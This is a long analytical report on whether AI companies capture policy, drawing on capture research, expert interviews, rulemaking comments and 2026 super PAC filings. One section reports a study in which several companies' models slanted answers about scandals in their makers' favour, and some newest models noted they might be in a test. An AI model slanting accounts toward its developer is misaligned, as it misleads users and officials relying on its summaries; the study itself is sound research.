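Fewer penalties are not necessarily a sign of capture. A bank's lobbyists may give regulators accurate information about its finances, and the regulators may rightly decide to leave it alone. Lambert reasoned that banks spared for good reasons should go on to do well, but the lobbying banks did badly. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, he reported a 12% increase in default risk at these banks and a return on assets that was almost 50% lower. They had expanded more aggressively before the financial crisis and ended up with bad loans. Lambert concludes that this fits capture better, but concedes that he can't rule out that banks also lobbied to pass on useful information.

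Studies in Lambert's review also link political connections to gentler treatment by the tax authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Another found that fraud at companies that lobbied took longer to detect.

### Regulators and their future employers

An official may also go easy on a company in the hope of working there. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tests this on US patent examiners, who decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners later join the law firms that file patent applications. After two years in the job, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

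Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications, most decided between 2001 and 2015, to the examiners who handled them and the firms those examiners later joined. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that went on to hire them. About 63% of all applications succeeded, so this is roughly 9 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

The patent office provides an unusually good test because it assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't pick out the easy cases from their favourite firms. The researchers could also compare how one examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated one firm, which removes the effect of generally lenient examiners and of firms that file unusually strong applications.

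An examiner might still come to admire a firm because its applications were good, and only then decide to work there. Several other findings count against this:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms that didn't hire them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did. In the strictest version of the test, they granted these neighbours about 5 extra patents per 100 applications.
- The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
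- Examiners who later left for private firms favoured firms near their old university, which is also where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. People choose a university before they see any applications, so good applications can't have caused this preference.

The extra patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners were letting weaker inventions through.

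A tacit understanding, or a habit of not annoying possible employers, would produce the same figures even if no examiner had made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods, which bar officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. Such a rule could deter talented people from joining the patent office, and the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder.

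Studies of other regulators often find the opposite. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms that defend companies against the SEC hire its harsher prosecutors. Being tough can impress a future employer if the job calls for someone who knows how tough officials think. Lambert cites a study in which financial companies that hired from a regulator were more likely to face action from that regulator. This could mean that hiring former regulators doesn't protect companies, or that companies hire them when they expect trouble.

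Patent examiners may find it easy to be lenient. Junior examiners have wide discretion, their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny, and each firm can see the name of the examiner who decided its case.

### Comments on proposed rules

When a US agency proposes a binding rule and invites comments, researchers can compare the draft with the final text to see whether the agency made the changes that companies asked for. This comparison is better evidence of influence than the final rule alone, but the agency may have made those changes for its own reasons.

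Early studies found little evidence that businesses had more influence than other commenters, according to the literature review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on AI policy. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. According to *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), one of these papers, by Yackee and Yackee, found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not.

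A larger and more recent analysis by Alexander Love, summarised by Tran and colleagues, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love argues that an agency is in a stronger position if someone sues when it has visibly considered an objection. Anyone who counts how often an agency mentions a company will therefore overestimate the company's influence.

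The changes agencies make in response to comments are often small. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy much less often. Agencies replied at length to legal objections but rarely changed anything because of them.

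Fan and Yao studied individual requirements, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. They used AI to match 70,075 comments to the requirements in 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, and checked samples of the results by hand. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, though, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The overall gap may exist only because controversial rules attract more comments and are also revised more.

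Two of their other results fit poorly with the idea that commenters drive the changes. Requirements that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support, and most of the revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on. Companies may have influenced some of these revisions in private meetings, which a study of written comments can't detect. Comparing the draft with the final text also misses cases where a company persuaded the agency to soften a rule before the draft came out.

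Even a clear match between a company's request and a final rule would not be enough to show capture, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in work that Tran and colleagues cite.

### What carries over to AI developers

The finding on access probably carries over best. Legislators are short of time whatever the subject, and congressional offices know who the large AI donors are without being told by email. CREDO's members were asking for a stricter rule, so a donor to the Public First network can expect the same advantage as a donor to Leading the Future. The experiment did not test how legislators respond to a super PAC that might spend millions in their district.

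The weak results on votes offer only limited reassurance about AI, because they come largely from gifts that the law kept small, on subjects where many legislators already had a position. Many legislators have not yet taken a position on AI, and in Grossman and Helpman's model of elections, that is where money should have the most effect. But the large stakes that make companies willing to spend more also give voters and rival donors a reason to watch.

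The research on enforcement and rulemaking applies where an agency can punish companies or write binding rules. The United States still has no such agency for advanced AI models, and the nearest match is the European Commission. If Gordon and Hafer are right, it is worth watching whether the Commission gives the most politically active companies less scrutiny than their record deserves.

Like officials who test AI models, patent examiners make technical judgments that outsiders struggle to check, and they could earn more in the private sector. But an examiner can look for work at hundreds of law firms, while a specialist in testing advanced models has only a few developers to choose from and may be judging one of them while looking for a job. That could make the specialist more tempted to favor a prospective employer.

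It would also be very hard to prove. Lambert could compare lobbying banks with similar banks that did not lobby, but there are too few AI developers for that comparison. There would also be too few decisions. Suppose that officials approved 63% of the models they tested, the same as the success rate for patents, and 73% of those from companies that later hired them. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 340 decisions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agency that tested 30 models a year would take more than 20 years to make those 680 decisions.

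## What interviews, press coverage and public comments show about AI policy

Since the statistical methods used to study banks and patents would not work for AI developers, researchers who study influence over AI policy have interviewed people who work on that policy, classified news stories, read hearing transcripts and counted the sources companies cite when they write to agencies. One team tested whether AI models are less critical of the companies that made them. This work shows fairly well how companies try to influence policy, but provides much less evidence of how often they succeed.

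### What experts and reporters notice

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer. The others were with researchers, staff at US think tanks and advocacy groups, funders, and people at four European organisations.

The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The direct ways were lobbying, incentives such as donations and jobs, information capture and cultural capture. The indirect ways worked through academics, the media, public opinion, or private bodies that write standards and audit AI systems.

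Experts described agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. They raised lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and academic capture, often through research funding, in 10. In nine interviews, experts said companies withheld information or released it selectively. They complained, for example, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

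Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, though a fifth expected them to become so. The interviews took place before the AI industry's large election spending, so these counts are a poor guide to 2026. But one expert had already noticed something similar to the threats in Chamon and Kaplan's model. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. The expert said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

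These figures show how many experts thought of a channel, not how effective it is. The table may also have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues chose experts partly through referrals and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so they heard from no one who was planning such a company's lobbying. Two of the four researchers classified the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The team reports that agreement was very high but gives no figure.

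In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape knowledge and public debate, followed by ways of getting around existing laws, such as copyright and privacy laws.

The team took 25 of these articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group (about ten articles) but only 3% of the second (about two). The revolving door appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second.

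Researchers who worry about corporate influence are likely to share articles about lobbying, so the first group can't show how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure probably understates it, because much lobbying happens in private and a news agency can report only what it finds out about.

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. Another team might therefore have reached a total very different from 249.

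### Whether companies have already captured AI policy

Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. The researchers warn that accusations of capture can be premature while debate continues.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and the United States had no general law on these models at the time. Companies may have wanted that outcome and got it, or Congress may simply not have acted yet.

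The experts also disagreed about what regulation should achieve, suggesting 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Two experts could therefore agree on everything a company had done but not on whether it had captured the policy.

Few of the experts interviewed worried that developers would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three discussed how regulation affects competition, and one of these argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Asked why a company would support regulation, one expert said some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies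 that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Birhane and colleagues are far more alarmed and urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Yet they state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or what causes it, and many items on their list do not meet the definition of capture used here. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a policymaker, and one that exaggerates what its product can do may not change any policy. The list also includes governments "adopting industry framing", but a minister who says that regulation would make the country less competitive may have heard the argument from a lobbyist or may just be worried about the economy.

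### Arguments that companies and legislators share

About half of the 100 articles contained arguments that Birhane and colleagues classed as justifying capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including the fear of falling behind other countries, came third.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees had heard similar arguments from companies, which told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, or that open-source AI was too important to economic growth to restrict. The companies also tended to move the discussion to technical details. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better than anyone else.

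Hearing transcripts can show how legislators respond to industry arguments. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

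Senators sometimes sounded more confident than the witnesses. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, which two of the witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for.

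It is less clear that the senators got these ideas from the industry. Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing, before Dally said it at the third. And the estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion came from Russell, a university professor.

Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which is an overstatement. The paper's table lists 21 witnesses, eight of them only as industry representatives, including three chief executives who testified about election deepfakes. Three more combined research with industry ties, and two had left the industry.

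No second person checked the classification. Leach's description of these beliefs as misunderstandings also relies partly on the view that AI models only copy patterns from their training data. The technology's progress since the hearings has made that view hard to defend. The transcripts do show that senators and companies talked about AI in the same way, but showing whether the companies caused this would require knowing what the senators thought before they met any lobbyists.

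### What companies cite when they write to agencies

Tran and colleagues tested the idea of information capture more directly by measuring how much evidence different groups give to US agencies. They collected comments from 40 federal AI dockets, the public files where agencies gather responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, although one of the paper's statistical tables lists only 26 dockets. The team left out comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664.

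An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out each sentence that cited a source. To check its work, the researchers had marked up 101 comments by hand. About four-fifths of the model's extractions matched their markings, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations they had marked.

The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They classified most of them with simple rules, such as recognising a government web address, and used a second model, Claude Opus 5, to look up the harder ones. They checked 623 of the model's high-confidence classifications and found 620 correct. Sorting the organisations by type was less reliable, with 84% accuracy in a test of 100.

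Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the statistical analysis compared comments of equal length. It also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. The table gives the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length, calculated from the paper's results.

| Who wrote the comment | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
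| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Businesses cited sources less than half as often as universities or civil society groups did. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

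In Wagner's account of information capture, companies win by supplying more technical material than anyone else can handle. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to this account. The interviews also give it little support, since only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned companies overloading officials with information.

But comparing comments of equal length leaves out part of Wagner's concern. If a company sends 40 pages with 20 citations and a charity sends 5 pages with 5, the charity cites twice as much per page, but the agency's staff still have to read the company's 40 pages. Citations are also only one kind of evidence. A developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model may cite nothing, yet give an agency information that nobody outside the company can check.

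"Business" here also includes any company that commented, not just AI developers. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the citations affected officials, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, although the researchers had expected them to be, as food companies had been in an earlier study of public health consultations. Only 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. If a few organisations are trying to fill the record with their own material, they may include civil society groups as well as businesses.

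Which group appears to dominate a consultation depends on how researchers count. Businesses were the largest group in Tran and colleagues' final collection, with 709 comments, but the two-page minimum had excluded 8,327 shorter comments from individuals. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that individuals sent 36% of the responses to an Australian consultation on AI, while firms sent 23.7% and non-profits 14.3%. The mix varied considerably across the study's three countries, partly because governments asked for comments in different ways.

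### Safety work as an argument against regulation

A company can also influence policy by pointing to its existing safety work. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can gain legal influence through technologies they present as protecting the public. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data (artificial records used in place of real ones) and federated learning, in which a model learns from data on many devices without collecting it in one place. They extend the argument to safety evaluations and alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

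A developer might tell a legislator that its own tests already catch dangerous models, so the law doesn't need to require testing. A legal requirement may add little if the tests work well and every developer runs them. But if the tests miss serious dangers, the developer has used them to avoid a law that would have protected people.

Companies that favour strong safeguards can have this kind of influence too. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees were concerned that voluntary policies set the agenda for regulation. The researchers cite as examples the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy the company wrote for itself. But they also say that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

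Yew and Judge's approach can explain how a safety claim might weaken the case for regulation, but it can't show how often legislators accept such claims.

### How AI models discuss the companies that made them

AI developers have a channel of influence that oil and drug companies lack, because people increasingly use AI models to find and summarise information, including news about the models' makers. For example, a congressional aide could ask a developer's model whether a scandal at that developer justifies new regulation.

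In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the test, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. With help from an AI model, they selected most of the stories from the *New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News. Four experts in AI policy and journalism suggested others.

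The researchers used 25 prompts. In some they asked for a summary, and in others they asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more or what policies regulators should adopt. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, content and completeness.

Some models are more favourable to every company, and some scandals are worse than others, so the analysis had to adjust for both. Suppose that one company's models score 3.5 on stories about their maker and 3.0 on stories about other companies, while other companies' models score 3.0 on both. The extra half point would be the favouritism Finke and Casper were looking for.

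Models from four companies showed favouritism. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the maximum), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. This is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale for xAI and less than 0.2 for Anthropic and OpenAI. There was no clear effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one response, a DeepSeek model rejected an allegation against DeepSeek as a reason for more regulation: "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic."

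Finke and Casper used AI models as judges, so they checked whether the judges favoured their own makers and found no sign of it. They also adjusted for the date at which each model's knowledge ends, because models sometimes rejected recent news as untrue, but the results barely changed. Anthropic's models appeared to express doubt about 22% of the stories about Anthropic, compared with 9% of those about other companies.

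The score measures how favourable an answer is, not how accurate, so the same gap would appear if xAI's models were fair to xAI and everyone else's were too harsh. Finke and Casper did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. A difference of 0.2 points might be too small for a reader to notice in a single conversation, but it could matter more across millions of conversations because every copy of a model leans the same way.

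At all four companies, the newest models showed the least favouritism. They may have improved or become better at recognising a test. Some of Anthropic's models mentioned that they might be in a test. They also sometimes warned the user that Anthropic had made them, which no other company's models did.

Finke and Casper could not tell why the models favoured their own developers. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the bias by accident, for example by training them on documents its employees wrote. A model might also develop the tendency by itself. Only the first would be a deliberate attempt at influence, but an aide who asked about a scandal would get the same slanted answer in all three cases.

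## What campaign finance and lobbying records show about AI money

Anyone can trace much of the AI industry's election money through FEC filings. But the totals journalists quote most often are those that political groups announce themselves, and these can be far higher than the totals in the filings.

### Leading the Future

Four people gave $75 million, nearly all the money that Leading the Future has reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and the same again on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Perplexity gave another $100,000. The dates come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that Molly White built from federal filings.

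Published totals for the network vary because some count money announced, some money received and some money spent. The figures below come from Citation Needed, Axios, including *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Date | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $50.1 million | Receipts the lead super PAC reported |
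| February 2026 | Over $125 million | Money the group announced it had raised |
| End of March 2026 | $75.5 million | Receipts the lead super PAC reported |
| April 2026 | Over $140 million | Money the group announced, including its affiliates |
| Early December 2026 | $37.6 million | The network's spending for or against candidates |

Part of the gap between announcements and receipts may be money that was never donated. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the network another $25 million. If the announced totals counted that promised gift as money raised, almost $40 million of the $140 million would still be unexplained. Some of that may have gone to the network's non-profit, Build American AI.

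The $125 million figure also appears where it is incorrect. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC in May, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and a further $50 million from their firm, which is apparently the same money counted twice. Adding the Brockmans' $25 million brings the total to $125 million, which happens to match the network's announcement. Koltai (2026) later wrote in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that federal filings show these donors had contributed $125 million.

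The lead super PAC's accounts rule that out. It began April with $51.1 million and sent $20 million to its affiliates during the quarter. It ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, so it can't have received much new money that spring. It had therefore received about $75 million by the middle of the year.

Transfers between committees can also be double-counted. Citation Needed puts the network's combined receipts at $80.8 million, including $5.5 million raised by Think Big, the network's Democratic arm. But the tracker's list of top donors shows only one outside gift to Think Big, $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. The other $5 million is probably a transfer from the lead super PAC, which had already reported receiving the money.

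The lead super PAC passes most of its money to other committees. Koltai found that by November it had sent $20 million to Think Big and $20 million to its Republican arm, American Mission. Totals for congressional races exclude the $3 million it also gave to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

The filings show links between advertisements that voters would be unlikely to notice. For the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The Public First network's two party arms did much the same in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

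Leading the Future spent about half of its $37.6 million supporting Republicans and 28% supporting Democrats. The network spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026.

### The Public First network

Public First Action was set up to counter Leading the Future, but its finances are harder to follow because its main fundraising body is a 501(c)(4) non-profit. The group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that figure against a list of donors. Anthropic had disclosed a gift of $20 million by then, and the company's total gifts reached $40 million by November.

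Most of the money the network had announced by June apparently came from donors other than Anthropic, although people often describe the network as Anthropic's. Subtracting Anthropic's $20 million and the few million dollars that individuals gave to the affiliated super PACs leaves more than $50 million from donors the public can't identify. Anthropic also barred the use of its money for elections, so the unnamed donors matter even more for working out who paid for the campaign advertising.

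By early November the non-profit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. It gave another $1 million to a third committee, Public First PAC, which passed most of its money to Jobs and Democracy.

Public First PAC names its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million on 4 May 2026. Five other people at the company gave a combined total of nearly $2.2 million in June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The tracker groups these gifts under Anthropic's name, although they came from individuals. Axios reported that employees of Google and OpenAI had also contributed, so some OpenAI staff were funding the rival of a network that their company's president had funded.

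PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* calculated from FEC filings that the network's two party arms had spent $26.8 million on federal candidates by 11 November. More than half of that, $15 million, supported Bores in one primary, while Leading the Future spread its money over about 50 races.

Accounts conflict over which network has more money. In the middle of the year, Axios reported that AI safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. But if Public First Action really had raised $80 million by then, it had slightly more than Leading the Future's lead super PAC had reported. Including Build American AI's money could give Leading the Future the larger total, but Build American AI doesn't publish its income either.

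### Meta, Guardrails Alliance and Innovation Council Action

Meta gives from company funds and has concentrated on state politics. According to Axios, it put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC meant to fight state AI bills that the company considers too burdensome. Axios also reported that Meta was putting $65 million into two other super PACs, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The $65 million may include some of the $45 million, so adding them could overstate the company's commitment. Meta also pledged tens of millions of dollars to a separate committee of its own that supports technology-friendly candidates in California.

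Much less of this money had visibly reached campaigns by the summer. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), attributed only $1.9 million in independent expenditures to Meta up to 22 June. The tracker may have missed some of Meta's spending, because state committees often report to state agencies, in different formats and on different dates. Meta may also have been saving most of the money for the autumn.

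Guardrails Alliance is far smaller and had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. Democratic organisers founded this super PAC with support from technology workers. It campaigns for strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.

Innovation Council Action is a non-profit backed by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Axios reported in April that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. The Nation reported that it had pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms. A pledge of that size could work as a threat before the group has spent anything, but it isn't evidence that the group has raised $100 million.

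Industry totals depend heavily on which of these groups they include. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, counted 17 committees in *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) that had raised more than $237 million by June and spent about $54 million. After the election, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cited a total from White's tracker of $79 million spent on 68 House and Senate seats.

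Koltai puts spending on political advertising in these midterms at more than $11 billion, so AI super PACs accounted for less than 1% of it. But the two main networks together spent about $23 million supporting or opposing Bores's bid for nomination to one of 435 House seats.

### Executives' other gifts, company committees and lobbying

In 2025 the Brockmans donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. They gave the same amount to Leading the Future. MAGA Inc. has no particular connection to AI, and none of the AI network totals include the gift. A donor to MAGA Inc. may care about taxes, immigration or Trump himself, so counting the whole gift as money spent on AI policy would be wrong. But leaving it out altogether would also be misleading,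 because the president can sign or veto a federal preemption bill and his appointees run the agencies that test AI models.

MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $471.2 million of spending between January and 23 November 2026. The Brockmans' $25 million gift, though large for them, equals about 5% of that.

Other OpenAI executives gave far less in 2025. Sam Altman's largest recorded gifts were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had given nothing to any super PAC and had no employee-funded committee. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal. But Gizmodo cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, joined early conversations about founding the group.

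Several of OpenAI's competitors do have employee-funded committees. According to PaidForPolitics, Google's committee gave campaigns $893,000 over the two-year cycle, Microsoft's gave $587,000 and Anthropic's gave $62,000. Even Google's total is less than Leading the Future spent supporting some individual House candidates.

Since OpenAI says it has no committee and gives to no super PAC, lobbying reports are the main federal record of its own efforts to influence policy. Lobbying totals are hard to compare with election spending because a company does not have to divide its total among the issues it lists. A chipmaker's total may combine export controls with tax, for example, and a social media company's may combine AI with privacy and child safety. Spending by Leading the Future is easier to attribute to AI because the group exists to influence AI policy.

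Federal reports also don't cover lobbying in the states. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for their preferred state laws, reportedly to build the equivalent of a federal law one state at a time. A comparison based only on federal lobbying would therefore understate what AI developers spend trying to shape legislation.

### Payments through newly formed companies

Public First's filings don't name many of its donors. The Campaign Legal Center accuses Leading the Future's two party arms of concealing who receives their money.

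Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. A committee usually doesn't have to list its vendors' subcontractors. If it pays an agency $1 million for a television campaign, it reports the agency but not the film crew the agency hires. The FEC accepted this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign because the agency was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

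The Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies in this case fail that test. By spring 2026, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its money, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid 94.4%, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave a mail centre in Nevada as their address. Neither had a website, and the Center found no clients for them outside the Leading the Future network.

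The range of services also looks odd for companies a few months old. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. The Center infers that other firms did this work and that the two companies passed the money on to them. If so, the super PACs should have named those firms.

It cites three earlier cases in support:

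- Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid suppliers through a company that one of its own officials had helped to start.
- Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, admitted sending payments for a phone bank through his media agency because the phone-bank company had links to the white supremacist David Duke.
- Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to hide payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her.

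All three ended in settlements, but investigators could identify a hidden recipient or a campaign official inside the vendor. The Center has identified neither, and it concedes that public records do not show whether the two companies have officers or employees of their own. The matching dates and addresses are good grounds for an investigation, but they don't prove that the super PACs broke the law.

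Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that established firms may want to stay hidden to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect a consultant to serve only one party. The Center filed similar complaints against a super PAC unconnected with AI and against a Texas congressional candidate, so the alleged practice isn't limited to the AI industry.

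The vendors' names matter because a candidate and a super PAC could coordinate illegally through a consultant who works for both. A firm that plans a candidate's advertising and also buys Think Big's ads for the same race could use the candidate's plans to place Think Big's ads where the candidate won't be advertising. An outsider who sees only "Lantern" in the filings has no reason to look for the connection.

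The Center asked the FEC to find "reason to believe" that the super PACs had broken the law, which is the threshold for an investigation. It also asked the FEC to seek penalties and an order against further violations. No formal reply or FEC decision had become public by early December 2026. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis. By then, the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, about three times the sum in the complaint.

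The FEC may never investigate the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about the AI super PACs. In an earlier case about a Trump committee, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, reasoning that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the company it paid was merely a conduit for the money. Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued over the dismissal, arguing that it would encourage later campaigns to route payments through a few reported vendors. That case was still on appeal when the Center filed its complaint about the AI super PACs.

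### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The two groups share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and rewarding allies in both parties. Leading the Future and the Public First network each have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, which follow the same plan.

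Crypto companies are themselves large donors, whereas nearly all of Leading the Future's reported money came from individuals. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $189 million in corporate gifts from the crypto industry for the 2026 elections by the time it was published, including $82.6 million to Fairshake and $56.2 million to MAGA Inc. The crypto industry's gifts to MAGA Inc. suggest that the Brockmans were following an established pattern when they funded both an industry super PAC and the president's.

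Crypto's political operation is still much larger than AI's. One crypto committee, Defend American Jobs, spent $72.5 million on the 2026 general election in races that had been called by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). That is more than the two main AI networks together spent on candidates in the whole cycle.

Stan reported that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, unspent money can be a sign that threats have worked, and the network had already made an example of Bores. But Sledge found that it had mostly avoided competitive races in the general election, and the campaign finance observers he interviewed thought it had realised how unpopular AI had become. The money could also have gone unspent because the group expected its support to embarrass candidates.

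## What the 2026 elections and opinion polls show

Most of the candidates the AI networks supported in 2026 won their primaries, but most of the Republicans they supported in close general elections lost. Neither result shows what the money achieved, because many of the primary winners were already favourites and Republicans did badly overall in November.

### New York's 12th District

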